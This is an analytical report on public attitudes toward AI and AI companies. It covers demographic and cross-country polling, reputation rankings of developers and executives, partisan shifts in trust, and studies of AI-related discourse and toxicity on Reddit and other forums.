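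Young people also have complaints about AI that are unrelated to jobs. A quarter of adults under 30 said chatbots help their creativity, while a fifth said chatbots hurt it. Among people aged 50 to 64, 20% said chatbots help and 7% said they hurt.

### Men and women

In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By 2026 the gap had closed, with 50% of men and 47% of women using them, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Men's and women's opinions of AI still differ widely. 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to be good for society, while 58% of men and 68% of women thought it was advancing too quickly. Men were about evenly divided on how AI would affect their own lives, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Among women, 17% expected a positive effect and 33% a negative one.

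Equal use may be misleading here, because men use chatbots more often and report getting more from them. Among men, 27% used chatbots daily and 35% said chatbots helped their productivity, compared with 20% and 25% of women. Men may be more positive about AI because it has been more useful to them, or they may use it more because they liked it from the start. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, since Pew has found similar differences between male and female AI experts.

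### Users and non-users

People who use AI are more positive about it than people who don't. In 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google. AI Expo Africa's *Google’s study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved* reports that 53% were more excited about AI's possibilities and 46% were more concerned about its risks. The share who were more excited was 69% among AI users and 86% among frequent users. Google presented this as evidence that familiarity creates optimism.

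People who already like AI are more likely to try it and keep using it, so frequent users would be the most excited group even if using AI changed nobody's mind. The figures therefore do not show that use makes people more excited about AI. Gallup found the same association in a 37-country study with Microsoft, which sells AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, who called causality "the biggest unanswered question". The Gallup study measured only one kind of trust, whether people trust AI to give accurate information.

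The American trend is evidence against a general rule that familiarity with AI makes people optimistic. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults using chatbots rose from about a third to half, but concern stayed level. This could be because the first users were enthusiasts, while later users needed the tool for work or had friends who used it, and kept their doubts. If so, the average user becomes less keen as use spreads. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reported that 68% of Americans who use AI daily said they were worried in the Gallup–Microsoft study. Following the same people from before their first use would show whether using AI changes their opinion of it.

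### Experts and the public

The widest gap is between the public and the people who work on AI. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was more hopeful about particular uses, with 44% expecting a positive effect on medical care, 24% on education and 23% on jobs.

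Experts know more about what AI systems can do, which is a reason to give their forecasts weight. But they chose careers in AI, and many earn their living from it. Knowing how a model works also doesn't give them special insight into whether employers will use it to cut staff. The survey is two years old, and experts' views may have changed since.

The public and experts may also be judging different things. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew asks only about general attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". On some questions, around a fifth of the public choose "not sure". An expert who hears "AI" may think of drug discovery and weather models, while most people in Gallup's interviews thought of a chatbot.

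### Differences between countries

American opinion of AI is unusual. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, and optimism outweighed concern overall (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, every one except the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most of the people who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

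On average, 57% of the people who gave these opinions had never used AI, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Gault gave 43% as the share who use it daily, but that is almost certainly the share who have ever used it. The results do not yet include India, Australia or Malaysia.

Ipsos also finds Americans gloomier about AI than people in most other countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and a majority called it mixed. Ipsos' 32-country survey in 2026 found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter in the university's yearly compilation, the AI Index 2026, reports that the share of people worldwide who think AI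 products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety also rose.

Commentators often describe the difference as one between Asia and the English-speaking countries, which is only partly right. When YouGov compared Western countries, English-speaking countries tended to be more negative than Western European ones, and Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, at 66%. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, described in Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. But about half of adults in Italy, Greece and Brazil were mainly concerned, as in the United States and Australia.

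Views also vary within Asia. The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about three uses of AI and related technology. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and surgery by robots. People in the Philippines were the most worried on all three questions. About 82% of Filipinos worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs, compared with 68% of Americans, 43% of Finns and an average of 60%.

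Bautista and colleagues also estimated that only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers lies between countries, with the rest between people in the same country. Even when this share, known as the intraclass correlation, is that small, countries can differ by 20 percentage points. For a yes-or-no answer, the usual formula is σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between countries on the log-odds scale and π²/3 represents the variation between individuals. A result of 6% gives a σ of about 0.46. If 60% of people worry in a typical country, then 70% worry in a country one standard deviation above it and 49% in a country one standard deviation below.

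The countries in this comparison were surveyed at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, with the United States surveyed in 2024. Pew's American figures rose 14 points within that period, so some of the apparent differences between countries may be differences between years.

### Why the richer West worries more

Expectations about jobs and economic growth may partly explain why views of AI differ between countries. In a 2026 survey of 15 countries by the research firm Public First, the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive (GZERO Media, 2026). GZERO linked the pessimism to fear for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism to hopes of economic growth and more opportunity. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries fits this explanation, since both concern about AI (Lippert,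 2026) and the expectation of job losses (Southern, 2026) were especially widespread in high-income countries.

Japan and South Korea are exceptions, because they are rich but comparatively relaxed about AI. Both have shrinking workforces, which may make automation more welcome there, but none of these surveys tests that. In YouGov's survey of Western countries, only 16 to 27% of people in work were worried about AI's effect on their current job. Their pessimism is mainly about other people's jobs, so it probably comes more from the news and conversation than from their own experience.

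Gault suggested that Americans were anxious because AI insiders kept telling them that the technology could end all life. The dates don't fit well, because American concern reached its present level in 2023, long before the warnings of 2026. Diego-Rosell raised the possibility that people who are already stressed and worried carry that mood into their answers about AI, but he said that Gallup's data cannot separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to everything else. His explanation could account for Egypt and the Palestinian territories, but it is harder to apply to the Netherlands, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland, which also rank near the top for worry about AI.

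Training is another possible explanation. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reported that people in emerging economies claimed more AI training and understanding than people in advanced ones. These were self-assessments, which may not reflect what people actually know.

Some of the gap may come from how pollsters find respondents. In a country where many people are offline, an online survey mostly reaches people who live in cities, have more schooling and already use digital services. Pew's 2025 survey found more concern among people with less education and people who use the internet less often, the groups an online sample is most likely to miss. Suppose that 60% of a country is online, and that 70% of people online and 50% of people offline feel positive about AI. An online poll would report 70%, but the true figure would be 62%. The error would be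 much smaller in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online.

Estimates of AI use show how large such differences could be. The Melbourne study, which recruited through online panels, found that 66% of people used AI regularly, while Gallup found that most people had never used it. Sampling explains only part of that difference, because the two studies covered different countries and defined use differently. Online sampling also can't explain the whole gap in attitudes between richer and poorer countries, since Pew Research Center combines telephone, face-to-face and online interviews in its surveys abroad and still finds more concern in richer countries.

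## What people think of the companies that build AI

Americans seem to think worse of AI companies than of AI itself. Navigator Research's national poll in October 2026 found people evenly split between favourable and unfavourable views of AI. Its July poll, which covered only battleground congressional districts, found that 23% had a favourable view of AI companies and 65% an unfavourable one, according to Navigator's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). The two results are not strictly comparable, but the choice of districts is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

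### Confidence in AI companies as a group

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026. Bentley University and Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and the news site Semafor reported that 27% do. This is roughly consistent with Pew's survey, in which about 35% had at least some confidence.

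The Bentley–Gallup question, like Pew's, covers more than AI developers: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Young adults gave the most negative answers, and Bentley University reported that 79% of people aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

The lowest figure comes from a survey that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, ran and paid for (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Of these, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI, while 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

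This result is awkward for Anthropic as an AI company, but low trust in such companies strengthens the case for the policies it lobbies for. Anthropic used the same announcement to promote its proposals for mandatory safety testing and for government power to block dangerous AI systems. The sample is huge, but the published margin of error of 0.6 percentage points does not cover the possible bias of an opt-in panel.

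People can trust a company to behave responsibly without wanting it to make the decisions, just as they can think a drug company is careful and still want a regulator to approve its drugs. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, 15% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure.

The government does much worse when the question is about using AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from a Morning Consult poll that asked 1,048 adults which institutions they could trust to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who said yes minus the share who said no, was −14 points for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government. Net trust in AI companies differed widely by income. It was +11 among people earning $100,000 or more and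 −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

AI companies are far from the most disliked businesses. Verasight asked whether several kinds of company do more good or more harm:

| Type of company | More good | About equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 34% | 40% |
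| Social media companies | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Tobacco companies | 7% | 19% | 75% |

About three in five Britons dislike AI companies, according to Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*.

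Laughlin described AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 brand categories in the US, which sounds worse than the underlying numbers. On average, 25.5% of people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco and 25.8% for hard seltzers, which are flavoured alcoholic drinks.

### Opinions of the leaders

The best-known technology executives are unpopular too. In Navigator's national surveys, 31% of respondents viewed Elon Musk of xAI favourably and 56% unfavourably in July 2025. The figures were 31% and 52% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that December, and 26% and 46% for Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in February 2025. All three were famous long before the AI boom, so these ratings also reflect views of other things, such as Musk's politics, Amazon's treatment of its workers, and Facebook.

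In Navigator's July 2026 battleground poll, 65% of respondents agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The first statement resembles a campaign message and combines several accusations, so someone who believed only that the executives had too much political influence might still have chosen it.

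In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov used more neutral wording to ask Americans on 13 November 2026 about the leaders of major AI companies. But the question names neither a leader nor a task, so people who admire one executive and despise another have to combine both opinions in one answer. Johnson (2026) claims more specifically, in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most American voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

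### The reasons people give

People complain more often about AI companies' motives and the harm they cause than about their competence. Laughlin reported that the criticisms adults most often agreed with were that people have used the companies' products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). A third agreed that the companies play down legitimate concerns, and 31% agreed that they put profit before the public good. Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilisation.

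The most common praise was that AI companies make information easier to find (31%) and help medical and scientific research (30%). Fewer people thought the companies were upfront about risks and limitations (13%) or that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy (12%).

In Anthropic's survey, 64% of respondents were at least somewhat worried about AI causing job losses, more than for any of the other 19 harms listed. The figure was 70% among people who don't use AI and 54% among those who use it at work every day. Most of this worry is about the future. When Verasight asked how AI companies had affected people's own finances, 25% said for the worse, 12% for the better and 63% not at all.

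Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. In Laughlin's survey, 33% said AI companies collect and misuse personal data, and 32% said the companies train AI on people's data without clear consent.

Privacy may matter more to people than jobs when they have to choose. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* asked 2,012 volunteers to repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists, a method called maximum-difference scaling that prevents people from calling everything important. They gave the highest priority to preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data, all of which ranked above concerns about the workforce. Just Capital then checked what 110 large companies publish about their use of AI. Only 16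 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, 27 mentioned human oversight, and 37 mentioned customers' privacy.

When Navigator asked people in April 2026 to pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics, 34% chose technology and AI companies, just behind oil and gas companies at 40%. Many people are also suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. In a Verasight survey, 43% said AI companies' own proposals for rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, for example by blocking competition. Only 9% said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33% weren't sure.

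### Whether people have opinions of individual companies

Many people who know a chatbot don't know the company that makes it. Verasight found that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Google's Gemini and 51% of Anthropic's Claude. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology surveyed 2,187 registered voters and found that 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, compared with at least 92% for each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, a fictitious company the researchers included in the list, so few people were ticking names at random.

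People can also have heard of a company without having a view of it. A *non-attitude* is a survey answer from someone who has no settled opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in the 1960s, after finding that many people interviewed repeatedly about the same policy seemed to change sides at random. People may answer because they feel they are expected to, and base the answer on how a name sounds or on their view of something related. Such answers are usually sincere, but they can easily change with the next headline or a different wording of the question.

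When surveys ask about executives, people who have no real opinion of them can appear to hate them. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey for CNBC that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. The share answering "don't trust" was 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir and 79% for investor Peter Thiel, compared with 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman. For Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, it was more than three in four, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

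Karp, Thiel and Amodei are much less famous than Zuckerberg and Musk, yet they scored worse on trust. In Navigator's national survey two months earlier, 8% had a favourable opinion of Thiel and 23% an unfavourable one, which leaves 69% with no opinion. Young adults would have to know him far better than everyone else for the 79% who chose "don't trust" to all have a negative opinion of him. Many probably chose it because they had never heard of him, which is reasonable but shows an absence of trust rather than an expectation of harm. Microsoft's Satya Nadella is not widely known either, but he had the highest share of trust, at 35%. Some respondents may have based their answer on their opinion of Microsoft.

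Offering an explicit "no opinion" option changes the result. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether an AI model was safe, 56% chose the option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

Open-ended interviews also suggest that few people have firm views of particular companies. For Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, 1,087 adults answered questions aloud in March and April 2026. Most had little to say about individual AI companies because they did not know enough to tell them apart. A 41-year-old Republican in Colorado said, "I don't think any company really thinks of whether they should."

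Those who did have opinions talked mostly about ethics, surveillance and profit. Palantir and xAI drew the most criticism, while several people praised Anthropic for its stance in its dispute with the Pentagon. Opinions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended more on what people thought of Musk than on the product. The strongest reactions in the survey were to Grok's sharing of sexualised images of women and minors, which disgusted people whatever their politics. A scandal can therefore provoke a strong response even from people with no general opinion of the company.

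### The Axios Harris ranking

In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation and OpenAI 68th. Axios (2026) explains how the polling firm Harris compiles the ranking:

1. Harris asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions of either kind made the list, so a company can qualify by being notorious.
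2. In February and March 2026, Harris showed the list to 18,523 other people and asked which companies they knew. Each person then rated a few companies with which they were very or somewhat familiar.
3. Harris combined the ratings into a score for each company, based on about 325 people and weighted to resemble the adult population.

Axios says each person rated three companies on seven dimensions of reputation, while The Harris Poll says two companies on six dimensions. Harris's number of companies fits the other figures better. If 18,523 people rated two companies each, the average company would have about 370 raters, which is close to the reported 325. With three each, it would have about 556.

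Harris also changed the formula in 2026. It removed questions about growth, innovation, values and good causes, and added one dimension, relevance, which measures how meaningful and present a company is in society. Axios reports that scores differ from the old model's by only 0.1 points on average. But rises and falls cancel out in an average, and removing innovation may have lowered some AI companies' scores more than others'.

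Sampling error could hardly account for the 53-place gap between the two companies. If individual scores for a company have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error with 325 raters is 1.96 × 20/√325, or about 2.2 points. If the 100 companies' scores span 25 points, neighbours in the ranking are about a quarter of a point apart, so a 2.2-point error would move a company about nine places, or more in the middle of the ranking, where scores are closer together. Anthropic's true rank might therefore be 10th or 25th.

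But the people who rated the two companies are probably quite different. In the Caltech survey, fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. Awareness was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, about 12 points higher among men than women, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. For OpenAI, the differences were 10, 8.5 and 20 points. Harris can give more weight to the few people without degrees who know Anthropic, but they may still differ from the many who have never heard of it. The ranking therefore shows only that people who know Anthropic think better of it than people who know OpenAI think of OpenAI, and the order might be different if the whole public knew both.

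### What the ranking shows about party

In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios, while Anthropic's was one point. Axios also found widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that all the AI companies except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

Splitting 325 raters by party makes the figures much less precise. If 110 of them are Democrats and 110 are Republicans, the margin of error is about 3.7 points for each party's average and √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.3 points, for the gap between the two averages.

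| Comparison | Reported | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's party gap, 2026 | 12 points | about 7 to 17 |
| Growth in OpenAI's gap since 2024 | 11 points | about 4 to 18 |
| Anthropic's party gap, 2026 | 1 point | about 4 points one way to 6 the other |

These ranges depend on the assumed spread of scores, and weighting would make them somewhat wider. Even so, OpenAI's gap almost certainly grew. Anthropic's gap is probably smaller than OpenAI's, but "one point" is far too exact. Fewer Republicans know Anthropic, which makes their average even less certain. Axios also picked OpenAI from a list of 100 companies, and the most striking change in a long list is usually partly due to chance.

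### Morning Consult's brand figures

Morning Consult's daily survey of adults includes people who don't know a company. It asks whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", and lets them say they have no opinion. The figures below combine the four answers into trust and distrust, and come from March and April 2026. The last column gives the share of people with an opinion who trust the brand.

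| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |

Among all adults, OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level: trust exceeds distrust by nine points for OpenAI and eight for Anthropic. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic leads by seven points. The Harris result is in the same direction, but the difference here looks much smaller than the one between 15th and 68th place. Morning Consult's samples are as small as 700 people a month for some brands. With 1,400 people over the two months, the margin of error on the seven-point lead would be about six points.

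Most people with an opinion of Anthropic don't use its product, Claude. About 26% expressed trust or distrust of the company, but Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of adults use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. At least three-quarters of the opinions must come from news, conversation or guesswork. For xAI, 20% gave an opinion, although only 15% of registered voters in the Caltech survey had heard of the company. The samples differ, but some of Morning Consult's respondents may have been thinking of X, Musk's social network, or may have had no real view.

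People trusted every brand in the table more than they distrusted it, even though AI companies as a group had a negative score in Laughlin's other survey. The surveys asked different questions, and "doing the right thing" is vaguer than "using AI responsibly". The word "companies" may also make people think of executives and layoffs, while "Gemini" may make them think of a useful app. Between April 2025 and April 2026, trust minus distrust rose by six points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic. It fell by 2.2 for OpenAI, five for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI.

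### Why the parties moved apart

Larger surveys confirm that Democrats now distrust AI companies more than Republicans do. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans between 2024 and 2026, and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure stayed at 59%. With more than 5,000 respondents, the margin of error on Pew's party gap is only about three points.

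In Morning Consult's average for ten AI brands, net trust (trust minus distrust) fell among Democrats from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Another chart in Laughlin's report puts Democrats at 10.9 for March and April combined, so the gap between the parties may be eight points instead of 11.

The Harris Poll attributes the divide to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's support for AI. Worries about jobs can explain only part of it. The parties differed modestly on this in Harris's polling, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. If fear for jobs were the main cause, there should also be a clear party gap for Anthropic, which sells much the same technology as OpenAI.

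A change of president seems to matter more. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Opinions of AI companies shifted in the same direction, but by less. Some people may now judge these companies by how close they seem to the president. If so, the gap between the parties could shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president.

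## How AI developers are discussed in online forums

Forum posts are a poor guide to how common an opinion is, because people choose their own subjects and post only when they feel like it, whereas a pollster asks everyone in a sample the same question. But the posts are a good guide to the reasons people give for their opinions. Posts about AI developers draw on several accounts of what the companies are doing and why, some of which contradict each other.

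### Competing accounts of the developers

One view is that AI developers are racing towards a danger they admit exists. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) begins with an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their opponents reply that anyone who believes AI poses such a risk should not be building stronger models. This view has many supporters on LessWrong, a forum whose members were debating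 how to control advanced AI years before ChatGPT.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think AI companies exaggerate what they have built. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for ordinary automation. They say inflated claims help a few firms sell products, justify taking people's data and gain power. They reject predictions of both doom and abundance because both treat AI as a single force with a will of its own. In an earlier post that Bristow and colleagues cite, Bender suggested that elites worry about extinction because little short of it would hurt them.

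Others suspect that the companies talk about safety to hold back their competitors. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared chief executives who would profit from strict rules to the bootleggers who profited from the US ban on alcohol. Bristow and colleagues summarise the companies' alleged message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made nearly the opposite accusation in a blog post headed "OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation". In this version, companies ask for rules on imagined future systems to avoid rules on their current products.

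Talk of extinction may well help AI companies with publicity, recruitment and investment, as Bristow and colleagues argue. They add that it does so whether or not the danger is real. The benefit therefore can't show that a warning is insincere. Verasight's survey found that many people still suspect the motive.

A fourth complaint is that the developers took artists' and writers' work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, note that artists object to models copying their styles, to the lack of consent and to the loss of paid work. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic who said that talk of a machine destroying the world crowds out such matters: "We're not talking about data being stolen." This complaint doesn't depend on how powerful AI is or will become, so people who disagree about that can share it.

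Many users think AI developers make useful products but sometimes spoil them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes an August 2025 post on X in which a user asked OpenAI, "Creativity was your company's strength, so why are you getting rid of it?" Such complaints also matter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers and company founders that the startup investor Y Combinator runs. Its users often build on AI developers' models and sometimes compete with those developers, so they have a direct interest in prices, reliability and any rule that favours large firms.

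### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues reject the stereotype, common among commentators, that critics of AI belong to either an "ethics" camp, which cares about present harms such as biased software, or a "safety" camp, which cares about extinction. Members of both supposed camps tend to think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Other groups fit neither description, including accelerationists, who want faster development, and open-source programmers, who want anyone to be able to run and modify a model. Each of these groups includes people with different political loyalties. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and don't count how many people hold each combination of views.

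The two stereotypes reflect a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this very unlikely will tend to dismiss a chief executive's warning as advertising, while those who think it likely will tend to see the same executive as reckless for carrying on. Because the two groups distrust the company for opposite reasons, it would struggle to reassure both at once. A safety report full of alarming test results might make the company seem somewhat more honest to the second group but look like marketing to the first.

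Interviews with prominent guests on the Lex Fridman podcast also suggest that people disagree mainly about what will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about the risk of extinction rarely disagreed about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected defences to develop alongside attacks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable. Disagreements about AI companions depended more on values and definitions, such as what counts as genuine human connection. Anonymous forum users may argue differently from famous people in long interviews, but a dispute over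 AI companionship became one of the largest online revolts against a developer.

### "Slop", "clanker" and "AI bro"

Online debate about AI has its own vocabulary. "Slop" means low-quality AI-generated content, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it word of the year for 2025. "Clanker" is an insult for a robot or AI system. It comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it for enemy droids, and spread widely in 2025. That June, Senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill that would let customer service callers ask for a human. "AI bros" are people who promote AI, and "cogsuckers" are people attached to chatbots.

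People disagree about whether the insult "clanker" is harmless. The linguist Adam Aleksic sees it as an evolution of racial slurs, and some of the jokes imitate historical discrimination against Black Americans. Others reply that insulting a machine does not perpetuate inequality between people.

"Slop" refers to AI output, "clanker" to the machine, and "AI bro" and "cogsucker" to other people. None of these words refers to a company. Someone who sees many posts that use them may think the anger is directed at OpenAI or Google, when much of it is directed at other users.

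### Who attacks whom

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of this hostility there is and who receives it. They collected 931,640 posts from November 2022 to June 2026 across 25 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. Fifteen of these oppose AI, four defend it, two host both sides, and four cover AI in general, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. The researchers removed deleted posts and those with little or no text, and calculated their percentages from the roughly 335,600 that remained.

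A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Harsh criticism of a company didn't count unless it was insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.4-mini then labelled the full set. Among the hand-labelled posts, the model flagged 79% of those the researchers had labelled toxic, and 73% of its toxic labels matched theirs.

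| Type of community | Share of posts that were toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Defends AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Opposes AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Hosts both sides | 24.7% | Both sides, about equally |
| AI in general | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The communities devoted to the conflict had a combined rate of 30.0%, nearly seven times that of the general communities. The difference between the pro-AI and anti-AI communities could be due to chance, because rates varied widely across subreddits.

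Multiplying the two percentages in each row of the table gives the share of all posts that attack the main target. In communities that defend AI, about 24% of posts insult people who oppose it. In the general communities, only about 3% of posts are toxic attacks on AI systems or companies. Some smaller anti-AI subreddits focus on the technology. In r/clankers, for example, 84% of toxic posts attack AI systems. But much of the abuse in the conflict communities is between users, so it is affective polarisation more than distrust of developers.

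The number of posts in the conflict communities has grown much faster than the share that are toxic. These communities produced 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. Their toxicity rate rose from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and then stayed roughly level. When people used GPT-4o to imitate Studio Ghibli's films in March 2025, the number of posts more than doubled, but the toxic share hardly changed.

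These rates cover only the text of opening posts, so they exclude comments, where many arguments take place, and images, which contain much of the mockery. In r/FuckAI, only 516 of 5,444 posts had enough text to include. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out posts that moderators had removed, which were probably ruder than average.

### Opinions of the products

On subreddits about particular chatbots, many people post because a product has pleased or annoyed them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts from 20 such communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified the AI systems mentioned in each post. Where a post mentioned only one, the model also classified the writer's attitude towards that system. It labelled 38% of these posts negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

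The model somewhat overcounted posts that expressed an opinion. Three people checked 150 posts and, by majority vote, rated 42 negative and 26 positive. The model's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 51 negative and 34 positive. If it made similar errors throughout, human readers would put the overall shares nearer 31% negative and 16% positive, with negative posts still outnumbering positive ones by about two to one.

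The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the positive share barely changed and the neutral share fell. Among posts about Anthropic's models, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the positive share rose from 20% to 35%. But positive posts about Anthropic's models did not outnumber negative ones until October 2025.

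Loyal fans do not explain Anthropic's better results. Although 86% of the posts about its models came from one community, r/ClaudeAI, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 37% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in communities devoted to Claude, compared with 29% elsewhere. The companies' users may still differ, since programmers who pay for a coding tool are likely to complain about different things than people who ask ChatGPT about homework.

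Comparing posts from the same communities shortly before and after a new release avoids part of this problem. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points, apparently because its coding tool, Claude Code, became widely available at the same time. After Claude 4.1, it rose by 6.4 points. A bug had made one version perform worse for several days, and some users thought the company was hiding the extent of the problem. One complained that Anthropic wouldn't admit it was still happening.

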